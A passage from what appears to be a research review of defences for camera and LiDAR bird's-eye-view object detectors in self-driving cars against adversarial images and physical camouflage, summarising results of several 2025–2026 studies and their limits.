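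Camera-only detectors provide more evidence about deliberate attacks. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) predicts the current bird's-eye-view features from the previous frame and the car's own motion, and uses the prediction to select information from the new images. In a preliminary test with noisy images, this raised the IoU for marking vehicles on the grid from 15.5 to 30.1, while ordinary ways of combining frames reached at most 22.3. The main experiments include three standard attacks on the images, but the description of the tests doesn't mention recomputing those attacks with the defence in place. The method could be added to the shared grid of a model like BEVFusion, though it would have little information about an object that had been hidden in every earlier frame.

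Two other camera-only studies show how much the results of adversarial training depend on the examples used. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), an adversarial pattern on vehicles cut BEVFormer's detection score from 0.618 to 0.191. After further training on examples with such patterns, the model scored 0.615 under attack. A new pattern optimised against the retrained model might still lower that score.

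Li, Xiang and colleagues trained BEVDet on a dataset in which a tenth of the images had small pixel changes. Their solid adversarial object still greatly reduced the model's accuracy, even though they had optimised the object against the undefended model. An attacker who adapted to the defence could do at least as well.

Other vehicles could supply evidence that a single camera and LiDAR lack. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) combines data from several vehicles or roadside sensors, continually estimates how much to trust each one, and weights its data accordingly. In CARLA simulations, this kept the combined view useful while some sources were under attack. The method requires other sources with a view of the same area, and it would still miss an adversarial object that fools all of them.
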